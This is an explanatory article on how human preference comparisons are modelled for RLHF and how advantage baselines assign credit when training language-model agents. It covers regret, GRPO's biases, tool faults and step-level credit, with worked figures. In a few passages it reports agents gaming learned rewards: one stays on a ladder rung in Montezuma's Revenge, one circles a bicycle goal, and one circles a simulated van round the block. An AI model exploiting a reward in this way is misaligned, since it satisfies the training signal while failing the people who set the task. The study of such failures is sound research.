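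The models can disagree even when there is no danger. In another example from the paper, an agent loses one point for every step until it reaches its goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. But the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The same problem arises in chess. The reward comes only at the end, so a clip of brilliant moves from the middle of a game has the same partial return as a clip of blunders.

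### Why outcomes can't show whether a gamble was wise

Regret and the change in expected return differ when luck matters. Knox and colleagues consider an agent that can take a safe 0 or gamble. The gamble has a 50% chance of winning 11 and a 50% chance of losing 10, so it is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If the prize were 9, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the agent should refuse. A perfectly consistent rater would rank the three possible clips as follows:

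| Rater compares | Prize of 11 | Prize of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Change in expected return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

A rater who compares outcomes gives the same answers in both columns. Her answers show only that winning is better than getting nothing and that getting nothing is better than losing, so the program can't learn from them whether to gamble, however many she gives. Subtracting the value of the starting state doesn't help, because all three clips start in the same state.

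Real raters are inconsistent, and their inconsistency could in principle provide the missing information. A rater whose inconsistency followed the formula above exactly would choose the safe clip over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Those choices are too rare for a trainer to rely on measuring their frequency.

The regret model avoids the problem but requires more of the rater, who has to know that the gamble is good even while watching it fail. The experiments on outcome bias showed that people find this hard even when they know the odds.

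### What people's choices look like

To test the models, Knox and colleagues had people watch a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants first learned the rules by driving the van, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

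They scored each model by its prediction loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Among pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same fixed amount, people tended to favour the clip in which the van's position had improved more, which is further evidence that they look beyond the rewards in a clip.

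The regret model also needed fewer comparisons. When the researchers split the choices into training sets of about 18 to 90, it was more likely than the partial return model to learn a reward that led to near-optimal driving. With about 180 or more choices, both models always learned such a reward. That result overstates how well partial return works, because the researchers had added a second batch of clips purely to help it. Without those clips, partial return had led to worse driving than moving at random.

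This task had no randomness, so regret and the change in expected return were identical. The experiment shows that people care where a clip starts and ends, but it can't show whether they ignore luck.

Raters may also be wrong about the best play. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The left edge of the grid is a dead end, but a rater thinks that a robot leaving there will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves to the left edge. A program that assumes she knows about the dead end will infer that she wants the robot at the left edge for its own sake.

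Their alternative is the *bootstrapped return*, which adds the rater's own estimate of what will follow to the reward in the clip:

score = Σ r + V(end)

The program learns r and V separately, so V can reflect her mistaken belief while r still correctly represents what she wants. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their assumptions, this method recovers her goals even when her beliefs are wrong.

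But the bootstrapped return does not subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip of an agent keeping a winning position it inherited scores higher than a clip of an agent turning a lost position into an even one. People may well prefer the first clip too, but this ranking would mislead a trainer who wants to know which agent played better.

### Changing what raters compare

A trainer can try to influence people to express preferences that match a given model, instead of looking for the model that fits them best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, mostly with the delivery van.

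The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret while people compared the clips, without telling them to use it. This only tests the principle, because a trainer who could calculate those figures would already know the reward. The second was to teach people to work out either partial return or regret and compare clips by it. The third was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

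In the table, p is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the change had no effect:

| Change | Intended quantity | People (changed/control) | Did choices move towards it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure | Partial return | 39/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Display the figure | Regret | 43/42 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
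| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10/10 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10/10 | No |
| New question | Partial return | 9/9 | Yes, p < 0.05 |
| New question | Regret | 9/9 | Not significantly |
| New question, task with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Not significantly |
| New question, task with chance | Regret | 10/10 | Not significantly |

Training in regret did not carry over when people moved from the van task to a spaceship task with different rules and rewards. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method than those trained in partial return, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the calculation tired them. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return. The researchers suggest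 teaching regret as a quick intuition instead of a calculation.

In the task with chance, tunnels sent the van to a random exit, so a good decision could turn out badly. Asking about decision-making should matter most here, but its effect was small and not significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it significantly moved choices towards regret. Because the effects of wording are this hard to predict, a trainer would have to test a question before relying on it.

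In most of the experiments, rewards learned from the altered choices also led to good driving more often. This held even for people whose training in regret had not measurably changed their choices. One clear exception was training in partial return on the original task, which made the learned reward worse. The researchers judged these results by comparing curves, without a significance test.

All the tasks were small grid worlds, and most groups had only nine or ten people. The significance tests compared individual choices, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so there is less evidence than the number of choices would suggest. The researchers also assume that both clips in a pair begin in the same state, so their results provide little evidence about whether a better question would help raters allow for different starting states.

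### When a program mistakes advantage for reward

Most trainers have used the partial return model, even though people seem to choose by something closer to regret. Both models score a clip by adding up one number per step. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) showed that if raters choose by regret, the number that best explains their choices is the advantage relative to optimal play, Q*(s,a) − V*(s). A program that assumes partial return learns this advantage and treats it as a reward.

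The mistake does no harm if the estimate is perfect. The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. The most an agent can collect is therefore zero, which it gets by choosing a best action every time. The same behavior is optimal under the true reward. The agent also learns faster, because each action's score already includes that action's consequences.

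Small errors in the learned numbers can make this fail. Adding the same amount to every step's number doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, so the comparisons can't determine that amount. If every number is 0.1 too low, a van that drives perfectly to a destination 20 steps away scores −2 instead of 0. If driving into a ditch ends the task at once and has a true advantage of −1, it scores −1.1, so the van heads for the ditch. If every number is instead 0.1 too high, a four-step trip round the block with a true total of −0.2 scores +0.2, so the van keeps circling indefinitely.

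Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that simply took the action with the highest advantage in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the highest score available from looping predicted which agent would do better. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each task brought the learned advantages closer to their correct level, but not all the way. Taking the action with the highest advantage avoids the problem, since a constant error doesn't change which action ranks highest.

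Mistaking *value* for reward is much more dangerous. This can happen if raters choose by the bootstrapped return, because they then favour clips that end in promising positions. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting reward for being close to success.

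They reduce the problem to three states. An agent waits at a starting point for an average of 100 steps before it can move on. It then passes through a halfway point, where its reward is −1, receives a reward of 20 at the goal, and returns to the start. Repeating this cycle earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward gives the halfway point +1 because it leads to the goal. Under this learned reward, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while staying at the halfway point earns 1. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

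Subtracting the value of the starting state prevents this. When an agent returns to its starting state, V(end) − V(start) is zero, so it gains only the true rewards it met on the way. Marklund and colleagues recall a 1998 experiment in which a program learning to ride a bicycle received reward for moving closer to its goal and learned to circle the goal indefinitely. If it had lost as much reward for moving away as it gained for moving closer, circling would have given it no net reward.

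### Learning the policy directly

If raters choose by regret, a trainer may not need a separate reward at all. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. In that version, the advantage and the best policy contain the same information:

A*(s,a) = α · ln π*(a|s)

Here π*(a|s) is the probability that the best policy chooses action a in state s, and α sets the weight on variety in the actions. The program can therefore replace each advantage in the regret model with the logarithm of a probability, and adjust the agent's policy until it fits the raters' choices.

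Suppose α is 1 and each clip has two steps. The agent would take the actions in the preferred clip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other clip with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the model predicts that the rater will choose the preferred clip with probability 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. Training raises this probability by making the actions in the preferred clip more likely and those in the other clip less likely.

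This also removes the unknown constant that sent the van into the ditch. The probabilities of an agent's actions in each state must add up to 1, so the program can't raise the score of every action at once.

With many comparisons per clip, contrastive preference learning did better than reinforcement learning methods on five of six simulated robot tasks. In a test with camera images, it trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a two-stage method that learned a reward first. But the simulated raters chose by regret, as contrastive preference learning assumes. Results with 100 or 500 real human choices were mixed. Contrastive preference learning scored 109 against the two-stage method's 89 in one test, and 48 against 72 in another. Hejna and colleagues think the weak result may reflect a single rater who had followed rules planned in advance.

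*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same substitution for an agent that is penalized when it departs from a reference policy.

The method corrects for different starting positions only if raters actually choose by regret. If they prefer clips that begin in good positions, the program will make whatever the agent did in those clips more likely.

### Judging a learner by how it usually behaves

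Regret compares an agent with the best possible player, but people teaching an agent may compare it with its own past behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain green squares. After every step, they rated the dog from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats).

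The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance. For two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight across the green squares, an "alright" dog took an unnecessarily long way round them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, all three dogs took the long way round. People's average ratings of its first step were:

| Earlier behaviour | Average rating | Sign of the advantage over that behaviour |
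|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that the others punished. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the learner's current policy. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses a person's feedback directly as an estimate of this advantage, and they used the algorithm to teach a robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a later version of COACH settles on a policy if the feedback equals that advantage.

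The ratings fit this account only partly. The alright dog was doing exactly what it usually did, so its advantage was zero, yet it got the lowest average rating. The difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't statistically significant, but both ratings were clearly negative. People may have been judging the dog's behavior against the task they were given as well as against its past behavior.

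If the baseline a person rates against changes as an agent learns, old feedback goes out of date. The person may give an early action +10 because it was better than the agent's usual mistake. A program that treats that rating as a permanent reward will keep reinforcing an action that the same person would now punish.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also use the agent's current behaviour, but to value the end of a clip. SP3O, short for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization, came out in August 2026 and assumes, leaving out discounting, that raters compare

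score = reward in the clip + expected return afterwards if the agent carries on as it does now

A rater only has to know how the agent she is watching will probably continue, not the best way to finish the task. The two clips can start from different states. The method uses neither a learned reward nor a critic.

The agent first attempts the task several times. The program cuts these runs into clips and pairs them at random, and several raters choose the clip they prefer in each pair. The program then converts their votes into a difference in score. If 73% prefer the first clip, for example, its score is higher by ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about one point. The program then changes the agent's policy to make the actions in the preferred clip more likely, by an amount that depends on this difference.

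SP3O's score, like the bootstrapped return, doesn't subtract the value of the start. An agent that inherits a nearly finished program will win most comparisons with one that inherits a broken program, whatever either does. Random pairing keeps this from misleading the agent. An easy start raises the scores of good and bad actions alike, so over many comparisons the increase cancels out and only the differences between actions remain. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are accurate and the clips come from the current policy, the updates point in the right direction on average. Different starts still add noise, so the agent needs more comparisons.

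With short clips, the score depends mostly on the rater's guess about what happens next. Longer clips reduce this dependence, but raters can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the total viewing time.

SP3O with a suitable clip length did better than the three methods it was tested against on the longest versions of three simulated robot tasks. When a 6-billion-parameter language model was trained to write less toxic text, SP3O did about as well as one other method and better than another. Its advantage in learning speed grew when the model wrote longer passages.

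The comparisons in these tests came from programs, not people. In the robot tasks, a program cast 50 simulated votes on each pair of clips, using the true rewards and what actually happened after each clip. In the language task, an automatic toxicity detector compared single sentences without using the text that followed. The results show that the method can learn from raters who follow its formula, but the tests didn't check whether people follow it.

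### Two answers to the same prompt

Language models have mostly avoided these difficulties because raters usually compare two answers to the same prompt. The prompt is the state s that both answers inherit, and its value drops out of the comparison:

[Q(s,a₁) − V(s)] − [Q(s,a₂) − V(s)] = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)

When two answers respond to the same prompt, a hard prompt makes both worse but doesn't favour either. The choice of preference model also matters much less when the prompt is shared. Knox and colleagues (2022) show that partial return and regret make identical predictions when two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance.

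The protection covers only the comparison, and doesn't extend to the scores that a program learns from it. Suppose a reward model has learned these scores:

| | Better answer | Worse answer | Predicted preference for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| Hard prompt | 2 | −1 | 95% |

If we subtract 4 from both scores in the first row and add 4 to both in the second, the predictions stay the same, but the better answer to the hard prompt now scores 6 and the better answer to the easy one scores 2. Raters never compared answers to different prompts, so we can't use their choices to determine which version is right. The model will still produce an overall score level for each prompt, but we can't check that level against the comparisons.

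Comparing raw scores across prompts therefore relies on an untested baseline. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring answers as training examples may mostly be selecting prompts with high baselines. If two models answer different sets of prompts, their average scores can differ for the same reason. Subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt removes that prompt's baseline.

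When two models each hold a conversation with a user, only their first replies start from the same state. Those replies lead the user to write different things, so the models' second replies start from different states. Raters can still compare whole conversations, which do start from the same state, but they then have to make a single choice that covers every reply.

Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers commonly train chatbots to maximise the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. This makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on later turns, but looks short-sighted if the score is a reward. The score can be treated as an advantage only if raters thought about those later turns when they chose. Adding up the scores over a conversation would bring back the van's problem. If the typical reply happened to score +1, a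 chatbot could raise its total by making conversations longer.

Long agent tasks are harder still, because a rater may see clips from the middle of two different runs. Suppose one coding agent inherits a program that it would finish 90% of the time and raises that chance to 95%. Another inherits a program that it would finish 20% of the time and raises that chance to 60%. The first clip ends with the better program, but the second agent increased its chance of finishing by eight times as many percentage points. A rater could reasonably prefer either clip, and her answer doesn't indicate whether she compared the final programs or the agents' contributions to them.

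## Using advantage to train AI agents

For many tasks, a program can check the result by running tests on an agent's code or comparing the agent's answer to a math problem with the known answer, so nobody has to watch clips of the agent. The trainer still has to credit the actions that led to the result, and most methods do this by subtracting a baseline.

### Why an inaccurate baseline adds noise but no bias

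These methods are versions of the *policy gradient*. A language model's policy depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. After a batch of attempts, the training program shifts θ slightly, so that each action the agent took becomes more or less likely in proportion to its credit. Schulman and colleagues write the average direction of this shift as

g = E[Σ ∇ log π(a|s) · credit]

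The sum is over the steps of an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest.

The simplest choice of credit is the whole return. But the trainer can subtract any baseline b(s) that depends only on the state, and g stays the same. Averaged over the actions the agent might choose in state s, the subtracted part is

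Σₐ π(a|s) · ∇ log π(a|s) · b(s) = b(s) · Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step works because π · ∇ log π equals ∇π. The second works because the probabilities add up to 1 for every θ. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this proof to language models, where the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far.

The subtraction is useful because it reduces noise. Suppose an agent inherits a nearly finished program and is equally likely to make either of two edits, one leading to a score of 10 and the other to a score of 9. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for the better edit and −0.5 for the worse one. The parameter then shifts by:

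| Baseline | After the better edit | After the worse edit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +5.00 | −4.50 | +0.25 |
| 9.5, the state's value | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 20, far too high | −5.00 | +5.50 | +0.25 |

The average is the same in every row. But without a baseline, each attempt makes the agent much more likely to repeat the edit it just made, because both edits score high. The small difference between them would show only after many attempts. With the state's value as the baseline, every attempt moves the parameter by the right amount.

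Errors in the baseline do less harm here than in sport. Selection bias in a sports baseline distorts comparisons between players who start from different situations. In the policy gradient, an error in b(s) affects every action available in s equally, and training depends only on the differences between those actions. The poker corrections tolerate bad value functions for a similar reason.

### Trading bias for noise

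The proof covers only the baseline. If a trainer also uses an estimate in place of the result, errors in that estimate can push the agent in the wrong direction.

Value added does this, because r + V(s′) − V(s) uses the critic's estimate V(s′) in place of everything that happens after the action. The alternative is to wait for the actual return and subtract V(s). That is right on average however bad the critic is, but it includes the luck of every later step. *Generalised advantage estimation*, from Schulman and colleagues, covers the range between these two. If δ₀ is the value added by the action itself and δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the values added by later steps, then, leaving out discounting,

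advantage estimate = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

When λ is 0, the action gets credit only for its own value added. When λ is 1, the intermediate values cancel, so the action gets credit for the actual return minus V(s).

Suppose a critic gives a debugging agent a 40% chance of success before its first step, 60% after it and 50% after the second step, and the third step solves the problem. The values added are +0.20, −0.10 and +0.50. Suppose also that the critic is wrong about the state after the first step, where the true chance is only 30%, and right everywhere else. The first step therefore has a true advantage of −0.10. Its credit depends on λ:

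| λ | Credit in this attempt | Average over many such attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | +0.52 | −0.07 |
| 1 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

At λ = 0, the agent learns to repeat a harmful step, and more data won't correct this. At λ = 1, the step's estimated advantage is correct on average, but a single attempt puts it at either +0.60 or −0.40. Schulman and colleagues consider bias the worse problem because more attempts reduce noise but not bias. They still recommend a value of λ between 0 and 1, because a large reduction in noise is often worth some bias.

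The discount factor γ similarly reduces noise by giving less weight to later rewards, but it introduces bias even if the critic is perfect. With γ at 0.99, training mostly ignores effects that appear much more than 100 steps after the action, which is a serious limitation when an agent's early choices determine whether a long task succeeds.

### How accurate critics are

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for RLHF, combines this kind of estimate with a critic that learns alongside the model. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested such critics on math problems. They took partial solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model, had the model finish each one 256 times, and treated the share of correct answers as the partial solution's true value.

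The share of the critic's estimates within 0.05 of that value started low and gradually rose to 65%. The researchers also gave the critic five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether it rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance.

The critic had passed the usual check, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. It could do this and still rank steps poorly if it mostly learned to tell easy problems from hard ones. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps barely change the chance of success, so ranking steps within one solution requires much finer distinctions. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

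### Scoring attempts against each other

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) doesn't use a critic, which is typically as large as the model being trained. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the model instead makes several attempts at the same prompt, and the baseline is calculated from the group's rewards. In the simplest form, an attempt's credit is its reward minus the group's average. Every attempt starts from the same prompt, just as every table in duplicate bridge plays the same deals, so the prompt's difficulty doesn't have to be estimated separately.

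Strictly, this baseline breaks the rule that a baseline can't depend on the agent's action, because the average includes the attempt's own reward. Murphy shows that this only scales the credit by a constant factor. With eight attempts, each gets 7/8 of the credit it would get if it were compared with the average of the other seven.

Suppose six of eight attempts would succeed, but a server fault ruins one of the six. The average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.625, and the credits change as follows:

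| Attempts | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Five unaffected successes | +0.25 | +0.375 |
| One ruined by the fault | +0.25 | −0.625 |
| Two ordinary failures | −0.75 | −0.625 |

The attempt that failed because of an outside fault is penalized as much as the two that failed because of their own actions. The fault also changes the other attempts' credit, because all the attempts share a baseline.

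### When blame for faults averages out

Faults that strike at random, regardless of what the agent does, don't change which action is better. Suppose one approach succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%, and a fault ruins one attempt in eight. The rates fall to 70% and 52.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.5, so the agent still learns to prefer the better approach, but from a weaker and noisier signal.

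The agent learns something different if faults affect only one of the approaches. Suppose the first approach uses a search tool and the second relies on memory. If server faults ruin 30% of the attempts that use the tool, their success rate falls to 56%, and training shifts the agent towards relying on memory. Even a small failure rate can have this effect when an attempt needs several calls. If an attempt makes six calls and any failed call ruins it, a 5% failure rate per call ruins 26% of attempts and lowers the success rate to 59%.

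A better baseline can't fix this, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change what training teaches on average, which here is to use the tool less. If users will face the same unreliable server, the agent should rely on the tool less. But if the server failed only because thousands of training runs overloaded it, the agent has learned to avoid a useful tool.

Tool errors are common. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) logged 177,700 tool responses across nine benchmarks, and 24,510 (14%) were errors. An agent can cause some errors itself, for example by sending a badly formed request, so 14% isn't the rate of errors outside the agent's control.

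*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a direct test in which researchers made tools fail at random during training, then tested the agents with working tools. Low failure rates hardly affected the final success rate, but high ones made training slower and less stable and noticeably lowered performance. These results fit the arithmetic for random faults. The example of the abandoned search tool is a prediction from the same arithmetic, not an experimental result.

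### Repairing or discarding spoiled attempts

The simplest remedy is to discard an attempt that a fault ruined. In the example, this leaves five successes, each with a credit of +0.29, and two failures, each with −0.71. Discarding the attempt is safe if the agent had no influence on the fault. But if the agent crashed the server by sending too many requests, discarding the attempt removes a mistake the agent should learn from.

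Another remedy is to resume from a point before the fault. *Belayer* (2026) warns that an infrastructure failure can change what a training example means, and proposes rolling back both the agent's context and its environment to the same point. Restoring only the context would leave the agent with a record of files or programs that no longer exist.

Trainers can also introduce faults on purpose. The developers of LongCat, a Chinese language model, gradually added tool failures and incomplete results to its training. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), this substantially raised the model's scores in faulty environments, while its scores on standard tests stayed the same or rose slightly.

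A length limit can spoil an attempt too. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a model to solve mathematics problems and cut off any answer at 20,480 tokens (short pieces of text). The training initially penalised truncated answers even when their reasoning was sound. When it instead masked those answers, so that the model learned nothing from them, the model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 30% to 36%.

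They later added a penalty that grows with answer length, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching −1 at the limit, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. This raised the score from 38% to 41%. They added their changes one after another, so each gain may depend on the order.

Masking has a drawback, because the model partly controls how long its answers are. In *VL Norm* (2025), neither masking nor the gradual penalty helped on a number puzzle called CountDown. Masking also led to the longest answers of the methods compared, probably because it doesn't penalize answers that run over the limit.

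### How dividing by the spread changes the lesson

The full GRPO formula has one more step, which divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Liu and colleagues point out that this creates a *difficulty bias*. When nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it enlarges the credits:

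| Successes out of 8 | Success, undivided | Failure, undivided | Success, divided | Failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says the formula gives its strongest signal on prompts that are almost decided and almost none on contested ones. That overstates the effect. The absolute values of the credits add up to 8 in the evenly split group and 5.3 in the almost decided one. The division does, however, reduce the ratio between the two totals from 2.3 to 1.5.

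*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that training without the division maximises p, the success rate on a prompt, while training with it maximises 2 arcsin √p when groups are large. The division therefore weights an improvement at success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Raising a success rate from 98% to 99%, or from 1% to 2%, counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Both quantities reach their maximum only when the agent solves every prompt, so the division changes what the agent works on first.

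Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies unfair blame. If all eight attempts at an easy prompt would have succeeded but a fault makes one fail, that attempt's advantage is −2.65 instead of −0.875. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the division makes updates disproportionately noisy on prompts whose rewards vary little.

GRPO also has a length bias, because it divides by the number of tokens in each answer. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth as much blame per token as one of 1,000, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". In their experiments, it kept accuracy about the same and made wrong answers much shorter. Since they removed both at once, the results don't show how much the difficulty bias matters by itself.

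When all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, none of them receives credit. DAPO replaces these groups with ones that have mixed results, and adding this step raised its AIME score from 42% to 50%.

### Credit within a long task

So far, every step in an attempt has shared one score, which becomes a problem as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) notes that software agents often take more than 50 turns. If an agent makes a bad tool call on turn 3 and the attempt fails, dozens of sensible later actions get the same low score as that call.

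This blame adds noise but not bias, by the baseline proof. Suppose the bad call leaves the agent with a 10% chance of success. The agent then chooses equally often between an action that raises the chance to 20% and one that lowers it to zero. With the group average of 0.625 as the baseline, the good action gets −0.425 on average and the bad one −0.625. With the state's own value of 0.10 as the baseline, they get +0.10 and −0.10. The difference is 0.20 either way, so the agent would learn to prefer the good action if it visited that state enough times. In a long task, though, it may reach that exact state only once.

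Bad steps can also get credit when an attempt succeeds. In *rStar2-Agent* (2025), models trained with plain GRPO to solve problems by writing code kept making faulty tool calls even in attempts that reached the right answer. The share of faulty calls in those attempts fell at first, then levelled off at about 15% for one model and 10% for another.

VinePPO, an early remedy from 2024, replaces the critic with fresh rollouts. The model finishes the solution nine times from each intermediate step, and the share of correct answers becomes that state's estimated value. The credit for a step is the change in this value. The estimates came within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. Nine attempts can't give an estimate that accurate when the true value is 50%, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9, so many of the accurate estimates must have been for states where success or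 failure was nearly certain.

VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems. Each round of training took up to five times as long as with PPO for a small model and twice as long for a larger one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer rounds that it reached PPO's best accuracy three times as fast with the small model and 1.5 times as fast with the larger one.

The method suits mathematics because a trainer can return to an earlier point by giving the model the text so far. An agent's state also includes files, web pages and running programs, and Zhang notes that resetting these can take seconds to minutes each time.

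**Comparing actions from the same state.** *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that finds states several attempts happened to visit and compares the actions taken from each one, so no extra attempts are needed. It adds the result to the usual score for the whole attempt.

In one of their examples, a shopping agent on a page of search results clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another attempt, it moves to the next page of results and fails. Suppose each success is worth 1, the agent buys the item one step after the correct click, and the discount factor is 0.95:

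| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit |
|---|---|---|
| Right item | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Wrong item, later corrected | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives average success rates over three training runs, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters:

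| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, with a critic | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, divided by the spread | 86.7% | 90.8% | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, undivided | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The step comparisons added about half a second to a six-minute training round. Dividing by the spread made little difference on these tasks, so the difficulty bias seems to matter less here than how finely the trainer assigns credit. PPO did slightly better than GRPO with the larger model, though the gap is within the noise. A critic with the flaws described earlier can therefore still be useful.

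GiGPO depends on states recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, but an agent working on a large program may never see the same state twice, in which case GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Someone also has to decide when two states count as the same, as *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) makes explicit. Two attempts may reach the same web page when only one has read the product's specifications. Treating those states as equal brings back the problem of unrecorded difficulty.

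Zhang proves that such gaps in the log can make it impossible to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose something unrecorded always leads an agent to pick whichever of two servers is working, so every attempt succeeds. Server A might work all the time and B half the time, or the reverse, and the log would look the same. A trainer could find out by restoring the same state and trying both servers.

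**Rewards for progress.** Setlur and colleagues add a reward for how much each step helps a separate policy, called the prover. If π is the agent, μ the prover and α the weight on progress, a step's credit is

Q^π(s,a) + α · A^μ(s,a)

The prover has to be a different policy from the agent. If they were the same, the credit would equal (1 + α) · Q^π(s,a) − α · V^π(s). By the baseline proof, the last term has no effect on average because it depends only on the state, which leaves the ordinary credit multiplied by a constant. A separate prover can reward useful steps that the agent can't yet turn into a success.

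The researchers trained one policy with the progress reward and another without it, on a simplified task where they knew the exact values. After 100 rounds, the chance that at least one of N attempts would succeed grew five times as fast with N for the policy trained with the reward. This suggests that it was trying a wider range of promising approaches. Real provers, however, have to work with estimated values.

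### Which methods lead in 2026

No method has a proven overall lead. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers published up to the end of July 2026 and declines to rank them, because they use different models, tasks and training budgets. Zhang checked 42 of the papers in detail:

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with one score per attempt | 40 |
| Test of the credit method's own contribution | 39 |
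| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most papers show that finer-grained credit beat a single score in their own set-up, but few show that the gain would hold in a fair replication.

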